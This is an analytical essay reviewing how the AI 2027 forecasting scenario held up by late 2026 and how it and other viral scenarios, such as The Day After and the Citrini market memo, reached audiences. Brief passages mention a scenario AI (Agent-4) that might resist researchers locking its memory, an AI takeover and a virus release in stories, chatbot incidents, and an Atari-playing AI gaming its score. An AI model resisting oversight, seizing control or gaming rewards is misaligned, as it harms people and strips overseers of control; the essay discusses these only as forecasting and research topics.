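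Some predictions were also hard to judge. AI 2027 predicted that deployed systems would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but users had provoked only some of Grok's behaviour. Lifland and Kokotajlo call the incident a potential counterexample.

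By August 2026, the biggest numerical error in AI 2027 concerned public attention to AI. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises the possibility that a different measure would have been better, since AI seems to be on people's minds much more than a year earlier. That may be right, but choosing a measure after seeing the result makes it much easier for a forecast to look correct.

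### The graph with the wrong curve

The authors regard coding "time horizons" as especially important. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures these by how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the growth of time horizons with a typical run of their model that, like the story, reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. They found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in that run, slightly ahead of schedule. But the graph they had originally shared contained an error and showed a faster rise. Growth was only 0.66 times as fast as on that curve, so a reader who had saved the graph to check the forecast later would have wrongly concluded that AI was about a third behind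 schedule.

One of the people who objected to the graph was titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name and published a long critique of the timelines model in mid-2025. One of the model's two methods extended the trend in time horizons. In the accelerating version of the trend, which got roughly 40% of the weight, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings therefore take

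4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

On this curve, ten doublings take 29 months and raise the time horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. They would take 45 months if every doubling took 4.5 months. Even an unlimited number of doublings on this curve takes no more than 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years from any starting point. titotal reports that when someone lowered the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

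According to titotal, AI 2027 had little evidence for this curve over other accelerating ones, and it treated the 10% as certain although that figure strongly affects the result. If the choice of curve largely determines the date, the calculation adds little to the judgement of whoever chose the curve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, apologised for the graph, and dropped an argument for acceleration that titotal had shown to be mistaken. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The updated model's median forecasts were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a probability of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027. They also argued that publishing an imperfect model is better than publishing none, because it lets people see and criticise its assumptions.

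The authors had formed their views and mostly finished the story before METR published its time-horizon graph. The critique weakens one reason for trusting the story but doesn't refute it, because the story never depended on that calculation. Readers who thought the charts had produced the dates were really relying on the judgement of a few well-informed people.

Later measurements can't yet show which curve was right. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months. At that steady rate, three doublings take 12 months, almost the same as the 12.2 months that the first three take on the curve titotal criticised.

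### Why 2027 was the mode

Readers may mistake the year in the scenario's title for a median forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the mode, or most likely year.

The mode comes before the median because AI can arrive decades late but can't arrive before today. In August 2026, Lifland forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. He gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. That puts 40% of the probability in the two and a half years before January 2030 and another 40% in the four decades after it, so each of those later years gets very little.

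A reader who mistook 2027 for the authors' median forecast would think they gave superintelligence at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and she might change her career or savings accordingly. If 2027 then passed without superintelligence, she would conclude that the authors had been wrong, even though they had thought this outcome more likely.

The grades are also easy to misread. The story's superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication, but Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, about five years after. Progress at a steady 0.4 times the story's pace would have been enough to meet that median, so a result of 65% means that reality was behind the story, but not necessarily behind what Lifland believed.

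### How the authors' forecasts changed

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. The table shows the dates by which two of them thought an automated coder was 50% likely to exist.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

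Several things changed their minds in April, including faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

A much larger change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

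On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This figure attributes 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI and assumes that the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). On this measure, reality was five months ahead of AI 2027. All six forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

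This supported the story but not the authors' model, which less than three months earlier had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. In August, AI's contribution to research speed had also been well behind the other measures in the grading, yet by November a closely related estimate was five months ahead. Either AI's effect on research is changing very fast or nobody can measure it well, and probably both are true.

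METR's estimate is uncertain too. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With an acceleration of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

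*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), published on 22 November, argues that people had changed their minds too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments, which a company would naturally expand if AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This is a good reason to ignore the polls, though METR treated them as very loose evidence.

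Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied only AI research. An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other jobs. The objection counts against the 35–65% forecast for all white-collar work but doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, agreed that forecasts should move earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. AI 2027's authors did not appear to have changed their forecasts again by early December.

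### Beyond the technology

Lifland and Kokotajlo decided which sentences counted as predictions, how to measure them and when to drop them. They published every numerical prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so a critic can redo the arithmetic, but many of the verdicts on the other predictions depend on their judgement.

A good grade would also mean little if everyone had expected the same things. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Those who had expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. AI 2027 also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred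 on most measures, but readers who came to expect faster progress because of it probably ended up closer to the truth about the technology than most people.

The early chapters of AI 2027 were the easiest to get right because they mostly extend existing trends. The later ones depend much more on politics, where the authors' record is weaker. Nardo notes that the authors predicted China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and that their models take the political response to AI as given instead of predicting it. Since August they have made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, so if governments intervene, nobody will be able to say whether those forecasts were right.

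A pace multiplier assumes that reality is following the path of AI 2027 at a different speed. The scenario's two endings split at the oversight committee's vote on Agent-4. OpenAI's revenue would have passed $18 billion in 2025 whichever way such a committee would vote, so the correct revenue forecast is not evidence for one ending over the other.

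## Films and viral scenarios as natural experiments

Some scenarios reach millions of people within a day or two, and researchers can compare opinions or share prices before and after. They call this a natural experiment because an event outside their control exposes some people to the story and not others. The audience encounters the whole story in ordinary life and without being paid, unlike volunteers who read a short text for a study.

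The main weakness of these natural experiments is that other events can change people's views at the same time. If a researcher surveys people a month before a film and a month after it, any change also includes the effect of two months of news. She can partly correct for this by subtracting the change among people who didn't watch. Suppose that worry about nuclear war rises from 5.0 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale among viewers and from 4.4 to 4.7 among everyone else. The news apparently accounts for 0.3 points of the viewers' increase, and the film for the other 0.3.

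That calculation assumes that, without the film, viewers would have changed as much as non-viewers. This is doubtful because people choose whether to watch, and those who choose a film about nuclear war may have been growing more worried anyway. Non-viewers also hear about a famous film from colleagues, so subtracting their change can remove part of the film's effect.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest and the suffering of the survivors. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that more than 80 million Americans watched. Researchers know exactly when viewers saw a broadcast like this, whereas people came across the video version of AI 2027 over months.

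Crossen and colleagues report little sign that the film turned the public against the arms race, though many people had expected it to. They describe random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Only a few hours separated them, so hardly any other news could have affected the answers. But viewers had no time to think the film over or discuss it, and after weeks of publicity, people surveyed before the film may already have been thinking about nuclear war.

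Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, describe a household survey that began two weeks before *The Day After* aired and questioned the same people again afterwards. They argued, there and in a 1985 article, that opinion polls had wrongly suggested the film had no effect because they concentrated on defence policy and missed psychological effects, such as how much people thought about nuclear war. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman reached a similar conclusion in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), which also used interviews from before and after the broadcast. The film made nuclear war more salient and more worrying, but views on weapons and defence spending changed much less.

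The As-If Machine experiment on science funding produced much the same pattern. The nuclear case is easy to explain, because supporters and opponents of the arms race already agreed that a nuclear war would be horrifying, which is what the film shows. Someone who believes that a large arsenal prevents war can see Kansas City destroyed in the film and want that arsenal even more.

Fear might make people less willing to act. Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would have less intention to work against nuclear war after the film, because it frightened them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. The study surveyed 63 undergraduates, too few to detect anything but a large difference between viewers and non-viewers.

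Comparisons over longer periods are harder to interpret. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* came out. A researcher with only surveys from 1982 and 1984 might conclude that the film had reassured people.

The film's most important viewer may have been Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the public did. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits "the events over the fall of 1983", including the film, with reversing Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Those events also included the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. As with Clinton and *The Cobra Event*, nobody can say what Reagan would have done without the film.

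### The Day After Tomorrow

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. Scientists do worry about the current, but the film's changes happen far too fast. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before and after the film's release for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Afterwards, 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to expect consequences such as flooded cities.

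People who already cared about the climate were presumably more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for characteristics such as political views, and the differences remained, but no adjustment can cover every reason for choosing a film. Even if the film caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points, national concern would have risen by only about one point, because only about one adult in ten had seen it in a cinema. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and would miss a change that small.

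The result suggests that a story can raise concern about a real danger even if it misrepresents how that danger works. It doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right, because viewers may have become more concerned either from picturing New York under ice or from picking up false information about how quickly the climate can change.

### A memo from June 2028

Share prices are a different kind of measure, since traders lose money if they are wrong. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah, who had suggested the idea. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

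In the story, the trouble starts when programmers using AI can copy the main functions of a business program in weeks, so customers demand discounts or build their own. Software companies lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers also lay off staff, so they need fewer software licences. Soon AI agents shop for consumers. They check every delivery app for the lowest price, which ruins DoorDash, and they avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which hurts American Express most.

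In Citrini Research's scenario, laid-off professionals cut their spending, so other companies earn less, buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". One product manager goes from earning $180,000 at Salesforce to $45,000 driving for Uber. In September 2027 the software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. Much of the money behind such loans turns out to be household savings held by life insurers, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 investors are asking whether even borrowers with excellent credit will be able to repay their mortgages.

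Citrini (2026) opens by calling its story "a scenario, not a prediction" and ends by reminding readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of these events certainly won't happen. In between, the story names real companies and includes invented Bloomberg headlines with exact dates and figures. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), published the next day, left the disclaimer out of its headline, which announced that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028".

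### The falls of 23 February

Gouws (2026) writes in *Technology is rain* that a link to the essay, posted on X, had tens of millions of views before the stock market opened on Monday. That day the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7%.

Commentators disagreed from the start about what caused the selling. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason, in an already nervous market. The next morning Guilfoyle (2026), another columnist on the same site, saw other causes as well in *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press's market report, leads with President Trump's announcement on Saturday that a new tariff on imports would be 15% instead of 10%, and doesn't mention Citrini.

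Several companies also had bad news of their own. The table combines price changes reported by Choe and The Edge Singapore.

| Share | Change on 23 February | News that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | Down more than 6.5% | The memo makes it the main example of a ruined business |
| American Express | Down more than 6.5% | The memo has it suffering most from agents that avoid card fees |
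| IBM | Down 13% | Anthropic said its AI could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike | Down 9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws in software |
| United Airlines | Down 5.2% | A snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights |
| Novo Nordisk (US-traded) | Down 16.4% | A weight-loss drug did worse in a trial than a rival's |

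The memo clearly didn't cause the last two falls, and IBM and CrowdStrike had more direct reasons to fall. The falls in DoorDash and American Express are the best evidence that the memo had an effect. Import tariffs have little to do with restaurant delivery, and neither company had an obvious connection to Anthropic's announcements.

Investors had also sold similar shares before anyone had read the memo. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did on the 23rd, as investors sold shares in companies that might lose business to AI. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that AppLovin, a software company, lost nearly a fifth of its value that day despite higher profits than analysts expected. Literary Hub's headline, *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story*, therefore overstates the memo's effect. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t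 Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) is more careful, and suggests that the fall on the 23rd may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate one company's news from the movement of the whole market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), an analysis of changes to stock indexes, gives the standard formula. The researcher assumes that on an ordinary day a share's return depends on the market's:

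share's return = α + β × market's return + error

Here α is the share's usual daily drift, and β measures how strongly it responds to the market. She estimates both from a period well before the event, such as the trading days from 250 to 30 days earlier. The abnormal return on the day of the event is then:

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Suppose DoorDash has an α of zero and usually moves 1.5% for each 1% the market moves. With the market down 1.04%, the formula predicts a fall of about 1.6%. The share fell at least 6.5%, so its abnormal return was −4.9% or worse. That is very unusual if its abnormal returns usually stay within two percentage points of zero. To study a longer period, an analyst adds up the daily abnormal returns.

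The method doesn't remove the effect of other news about the same company. It can also remove part of the memo's own effect, because if the memo frightened investors so badly that the whole market fell, the formula treats that fall as the market's ordinary movement. Researchers can reduce the problem of other news by combining many events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, compares share prices around a series of AI model releases, so that a coincidence on any one date matters less. Researchers can't do this with the Citrini memo because it was published only once.

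By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an event study of the memo. The closest study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), examines Anthropic's announcements about old computer systems. Gong used 31 companies: eight that sell services for such systems; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on them; and seven other technology companies as a benchmark in place of the whole market. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the service companies had an average abnormal return of −6.4% and the financial companies −2.6%. Gong attributes this to news about what AI agents can do.

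Nearly all of the fall that Gong measured came on 23 February, the memo's first trading day. For 24 and 25 February alone, Gong reports abnormal returns of only −0.9% for the service companies and +0.3% for the financial ones. Subtracting these from the full-period results gives −5.5% and −2.9% for the 23rd.

Anthropic's announcement explains the share-price falls at service companies, including IBM, well, but not those at banks and insurers, because, as Gong points out, cheaper modernisation could save them money. The memo predicts trouble for card companies, lenders and insurers, and it names American Express and Capital One, both in Gong's financial group, among the losers. Financial shares were also the worst-performing sector of the S&P 500 that day, down 3.3%, according to AKP's *U.S. stocks sink as AI concerns, trade tensions weigh on market* (2026).

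The benchmark probably makes these falls look smaller than they were. It includes ServiceNow and Salesforce, which both cut jobs in the memo, and The Edge Singapore reports that a fund of software shares fell 4.8% on the 23rd. If the benchmark also fell, Gong's calculation subtracted some of the effect of AI fears from every other company's result.

The memo probably caused much of the fall in DoorDash's and American Express's share prices, and perhaps some of the fall in financial shares generally. It is unknown how much it contributed to the 1% fall in the S&P 500.

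### What the traders were reacting to

Traders may have learned something from the memo. It contains no secret data and its headlines are invented, but it draws connections that some investors may have missed, such as those between office workers' salaries and the safety of mortgages, or between loans to software companies and life insurance. On this explanation, investors who found those connections convincing had a reason to sell.

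Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, answered the memo on these terms in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (24 February 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the reply in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and surveys showed that daily use of AI at work was stable. Flight argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, even if the technology improves itself. He added that replacing many office workers would take so much computing power that its price would rise, and companies would stop once AI cost more than people.

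The figures on jobs are weaker evidence than they look, because the memo puts the collapse in white-collar job postings in late 2026. Flight's argument about spending is stronger. When AI makes production cheaper, somebody receives the gains, as lower prices or higher profits. For total demand to collapse, wages would have to collapse and the owners of capital would have to spend almost none of their extra income. CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* reports a similar objection from Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the memo "excellent speculative fiction" but thought prices would fall as fast as wages.

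Workers could still do badly without such a collapse. Lichtenberg describes a partial defence of the memo based on the "Engels' pause", a period during Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew while wages stagnated. This precedent supports the memo's picture of workers losing out while the economy grows, but not its financial crash.

If traders had sold because of the memo's arguments, a good rebuttal should have led some of them to buy again. In Gong's data, financial companies regained only 0.3% relative to the benchmark on 24 and 25 February, and the service companies fell further. But many traders may not have seen Flight's reply by then, and some may have read it and disagreed.

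The danger was also probably not news to investors who had been selling software shares for weeks. Perhaps the memo made a familiar danger easier to picture. An investor who had vaguely worried about AI could now imagine American Express losing its customers, down to the wording of the headlines. This imagined-experience account would explain why shares of companies with a large part in the story fell so far. But those shares would also have fallen if investors had simply never considered that AI agents might avoid card fees.

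The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which took the form of news reports of a Martian invasion. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman writes that thousands of Americans panicked even though the programme included occasional reminders that it was a drama. Historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. The blog post *When Science Fiction Moved the Markets* (2026) quotes Krugman as saying that it is always hard to know why prices move on a given day, and that the memo "may have played a role".

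The comparison fits the memo's format better than it fits the memo's readers. Listeners who fled in 1938 thought that Martians had landed, but anyone who read the memo's first lines knew that it described an imaginary 2028. Professional traders who reacted to it would have known it was fiction, unless they saw only a headline like Invezz's.

They could also have sold without being moved by the memo. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Suppose a trader holds a share worth $100 and thinks the memo is nonsense. If she expects frightened people to push the price down to $94, she can sell at $98, buy the share back at $94 and be $4 better off than if she had held on. Her sale helps push the price down. If enough traders think this way, a story can lower prices even though hardly anyone believes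 it.

Citrini's outlook fits this explanation, since Literary Hub quotes the firm's belief that "narratives drive markets more than any other factor". Choe reports that American shares were briefly up on Monday morning, although millions of people had seen the link by then. Investors the memo persuaded or frightened on Sunday night had no reason to wait to sell. A fall that builds during the day looks more like traders responding to each other, though it could also reflect later news. The index also may not show how DoorDash's shares moved at the opening.

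The memo may have mattered mostly because of its timing. Investors were already looking for the next industry that AI would damage, and the memo gave them all the same list of companies on the same weekend. *Worried About Citrini's Report?* in Barron's similarly argues that shares fell largely because the market was already on edge. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* is a companion scenario with the same premise and a happy ending, and no comparable rally followed it. That is only weak evidence that frightening stories have more power, because Bloch's version came later and got far less publicity.

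Later share prices can't show whether the memo gave investors sound new information or only scared them. Falls caused by sound information should have lasted, while falls caused by a scare should have reversed within weeks. But on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and oil prices jumped. Culpium's *Ray Dalio, Citrini and the KOSPI's Plunge* reports that South Korea's main share index then fell 12% in a day. Any study that follows prices into March has to separate the memo's effects from those of the war.

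A better study would list every company in the memo before looking at any prices, and compare each with a close rival not mentioned in it. A difference in how their prices moved would show that the memo had an effect, but not why. To learn why, researchers would have had to ask traders on the day whether they had read the memo, whether they believed it, and what they expected everyone else to do.

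## Who AI 2027 reached and what they took from it

The evidence of how people read AI 2027 in ordinary life consists of visits, comments, blog posts, bets and a few political remarks, since no experimenter observed them reading it. In the first few weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers of one long interview with two of the authors. By August 2026 Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode, were calling AI 2027 "a scenario read by millions". That may be true, but visitor counts can't confirm it, because a visitor may leave after a paragraph.

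### Nine million views

The largest known audience came from *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video released on 9 July 2025. It retold the story for a new YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers tackling the world's most pressing problems. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million, and 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million.

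By December, people had watched the video for 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of its length. Most may have left after about ten minutes, or a minority may have stayed to the end while the rest left almost at once. Even in the second case, at most 29% of views, about 2.6 million, lasted to the end. Most views therefore stopped before the ending, though the team thinks its emotional weight helped make the video a success.

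View counts also depend on a video's title and thumbnail. The team kept testing new ones after the launch and considers this crucial. Its second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had only 2.7 million views, but people watched 35% of its length on average. The AI 2027 video was shared more, with 4% of its traffic coming from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the Grok video.

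The AI 2027 video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents for each hour watched. The team guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33. The range is wide because the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do. When a commenter asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the team replied that it had no final measure of success yet and didn't know how much impact it was having. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure what to ask of them.

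### What viewers and readers said

Of the people who rated the video, 97.3% liked it. Some commenters praised the storytelling, the production and Aric Floyd's presenting. Others called it speculative or alarmist, disliked the rivalry between the United States and China, or insisted that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. The video received about one comment for every 250 views, and people who stopped watching early were probably less likely to comment.

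One viewer's comment is relevant to the two accounts of how scenarios work. When Chana and Floyd announced the video online, the viewer replied that they had already read AI 2027 but "didn't get as emotional then" as when watching. Since they knew the plot, the extra feeling more likely came from the presenter's voice and the lighting than from new information. But the viewer didn't say whether the feeling changed any belief, and nobody knows how many others had the same reaction.

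*Notes on AI 2027* was written by a programmer who had once trained an AI to play Atari games and watched it find absurd ways to run up its score. To the programmer, the prediction's date and accuracy mattered less than having "a fully plausible path laid out with clarity". That is a fair description of what AI 2027 offers, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments give reason to distrust the impression, because a chain of plausible steps tends to seem more probable than it is. *Superintelligence?* calls the video "wildly speculative" and argues that limits on computing power and on AI's handling of context would prevent the future it describes.

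Some readers reworked the scenario themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that a writer called Yitzi wrote an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. They replied that this could happen, and that such shocks are one reason their median date is later than their most likely date. A reader who can change an assumption and work out the consequences has understood how the scenario works, whether or not they believe it.

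Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist when the company locks its shared memory, since it should be able to predict how researchers might catch it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, or might not learn of the decision in time. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, bet $800 against the authors' $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Those odds make sense only for someone who gives the newer scenario less than a one-in-nine chance of matching the older one. These readers took checkable claims from the text, but they already knew the subject well, so they are a poor guide to what millions of YouTube viewers learned.

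### A story in place of an argument

Matt Reardon criticised the video for not making an argument. It shows an AI takeover happening without establishing that one would.

Chana and Floyd had chosen a story because their channel was new. They thought a video explaining why AI might threaten humanity would depend more on viewers already trusting them, while a story would give strangers a reason to keep watching. That makes sense as a way to get attention, but it makes Reardon's complaint more serious. Viewers who have no reason to trust the storyteller should give the story little weight as evidence unless they can check the steps themselves, and they need the argument to do that.

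The team later accepted part of this. 80,000 Hours said it had been "circling around the central message" in its first two videos and wanted to go through a whole argument at least once. It did so in a video about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which combined the book's fictional scenario with interviews and explanation. One viewer still couldn't tell why the AI in the story released a virus. Another thought the video was too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested the script on anyone.

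A second criticism of the AI 2027 video is that it left out caveats. One critic said it should have put three up front: the forecast rests on its authors' intuitions, their modelling choices largely determine the headline dates, and they relied heavily on METR's graph of coding time horizons, whose methods other researchers have attacked. The critic also cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches unlikely to reach AGI.

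The complaint about METR's graph is the weakest, since the authors had mostly finished the story before METR published the graph. The survey also turned out to be a poor guide to the technology, because experts later underestimated how fast AI would improve. But viewers in July 2025 still needed to know that most experts disagreed. The point about intuitions is the strongest, since viewers who saw the charts could easily assume that the year 2027 came from a calculation.

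The written scenario is more open about its uncertainty. In an expandable box, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than they describe, so a year's events might take ten weeks or five years. Journalists also simplified the message. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and Douthat's introduction asked when Skynet, the murderous AI of the Terminator films, would be operational.

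### The Chinese versions

AI 2027 portrays China as a thief and a rival, but audiences there mostly did not encounter the same story. A search of Chinese-language platforms, focused on 4 to 7 April 2025, found nine articles, videos, posts and discussions, many of which left out China.

The most prominent Chinese coverage of AI 2027 was an article carried by two large news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline omitted every event involving China, including China's theft of the AI. A 46-minute excerpt from an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander ended before they discussed the race with China. Self-censorship is the most likely reason for these omissions, although editors or officials may have intervened. The original website remained accessible in China.

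Readers disagreed about whether AI 2027 was a forecast or science fiction. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, one user took the scenario seriously because of Kokotajlo's record, while others dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was an attempt to influence American policy. Many objected to its portrayal of China. The most faithful summary was titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", and calling it fiction apparently let the author mention Taiwan and stolen models. A personal blog was also unusually frank about China but left out the slowdown ending, so its readers got a story in which disaster looked inevitable.

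Few people seem to have seen most of these pieces. The summary labelled as science fiction had 24 views two weeks later, the interview excerpt 844, and the only full translation 105, but the Zhihu discussion had more than 155,000. Nobody outside the two news platforms knows how many people read their article. Several pieces made the same mistake, giving the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, so their writers probably copied from each other and the nine pieces don't represent nine independent readings. The search covered only the first days, so it can't show whether interest grew later.

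### Officials who read it

The best-known reader of AI 2027 is JD Vance, the American vice president, whom Rodriguez and Cox name in their introduction. There is less evidence that readers talked about the scenario's subject than that they read it, and less still that they acted on it.

In February 2025, before the scenario came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. In May, days after interviewing Kokotajlo, Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome. Catholic News Agency (2025) quotes Vance as saying that the American government "is not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, and that the Church is. When they discussed pausing AI development if it got out of control, Vance didn't reject the idea but raised the question of whether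 China would pause too.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about that answer. One thought it showed that AI 2027 had completely failed, because Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Another thought it was a remarkable success that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. The second view takes better account of the starting point, since Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. But neither person can know what Vance would have answered if he hadn't read the scenario. A politician is also likely to say different things in a summit speech than in a long conversation with a sympathetic columnist.

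Actions are even harder to trace to AI 2027. Platformer reported that the Trump administration was reconsidering its stance on AI risk because of a new frontier model, and an official who sees an AI do something alarming doesn't need a story to imagine it.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI 2027 had gone "mega viral" and that his team thinks it helped advance the debate. He also said that after the team published AI 2040, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. He found this encouraging but didn't say that either scenario had caused it. Some of the signatories had probably read AI 2027, and his team had given a talk at OpenAI. But the signatories also worked every day with the systems that the petition was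 about, and that experience alone could have persuaded them.

### A forecast with two buttons

One reader praised AI 2027 as an advocacy document. In this reader's view, its structure amounts to a policy recommendation, whether or not its authors intended one. The story ends with a choice between a green button for the slowdown and a red one for the race. In the slowdown ending, the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside overseers, and the story describes these steps in enough detail that a real official could imagine taking them. The supporting research is on separate pages.

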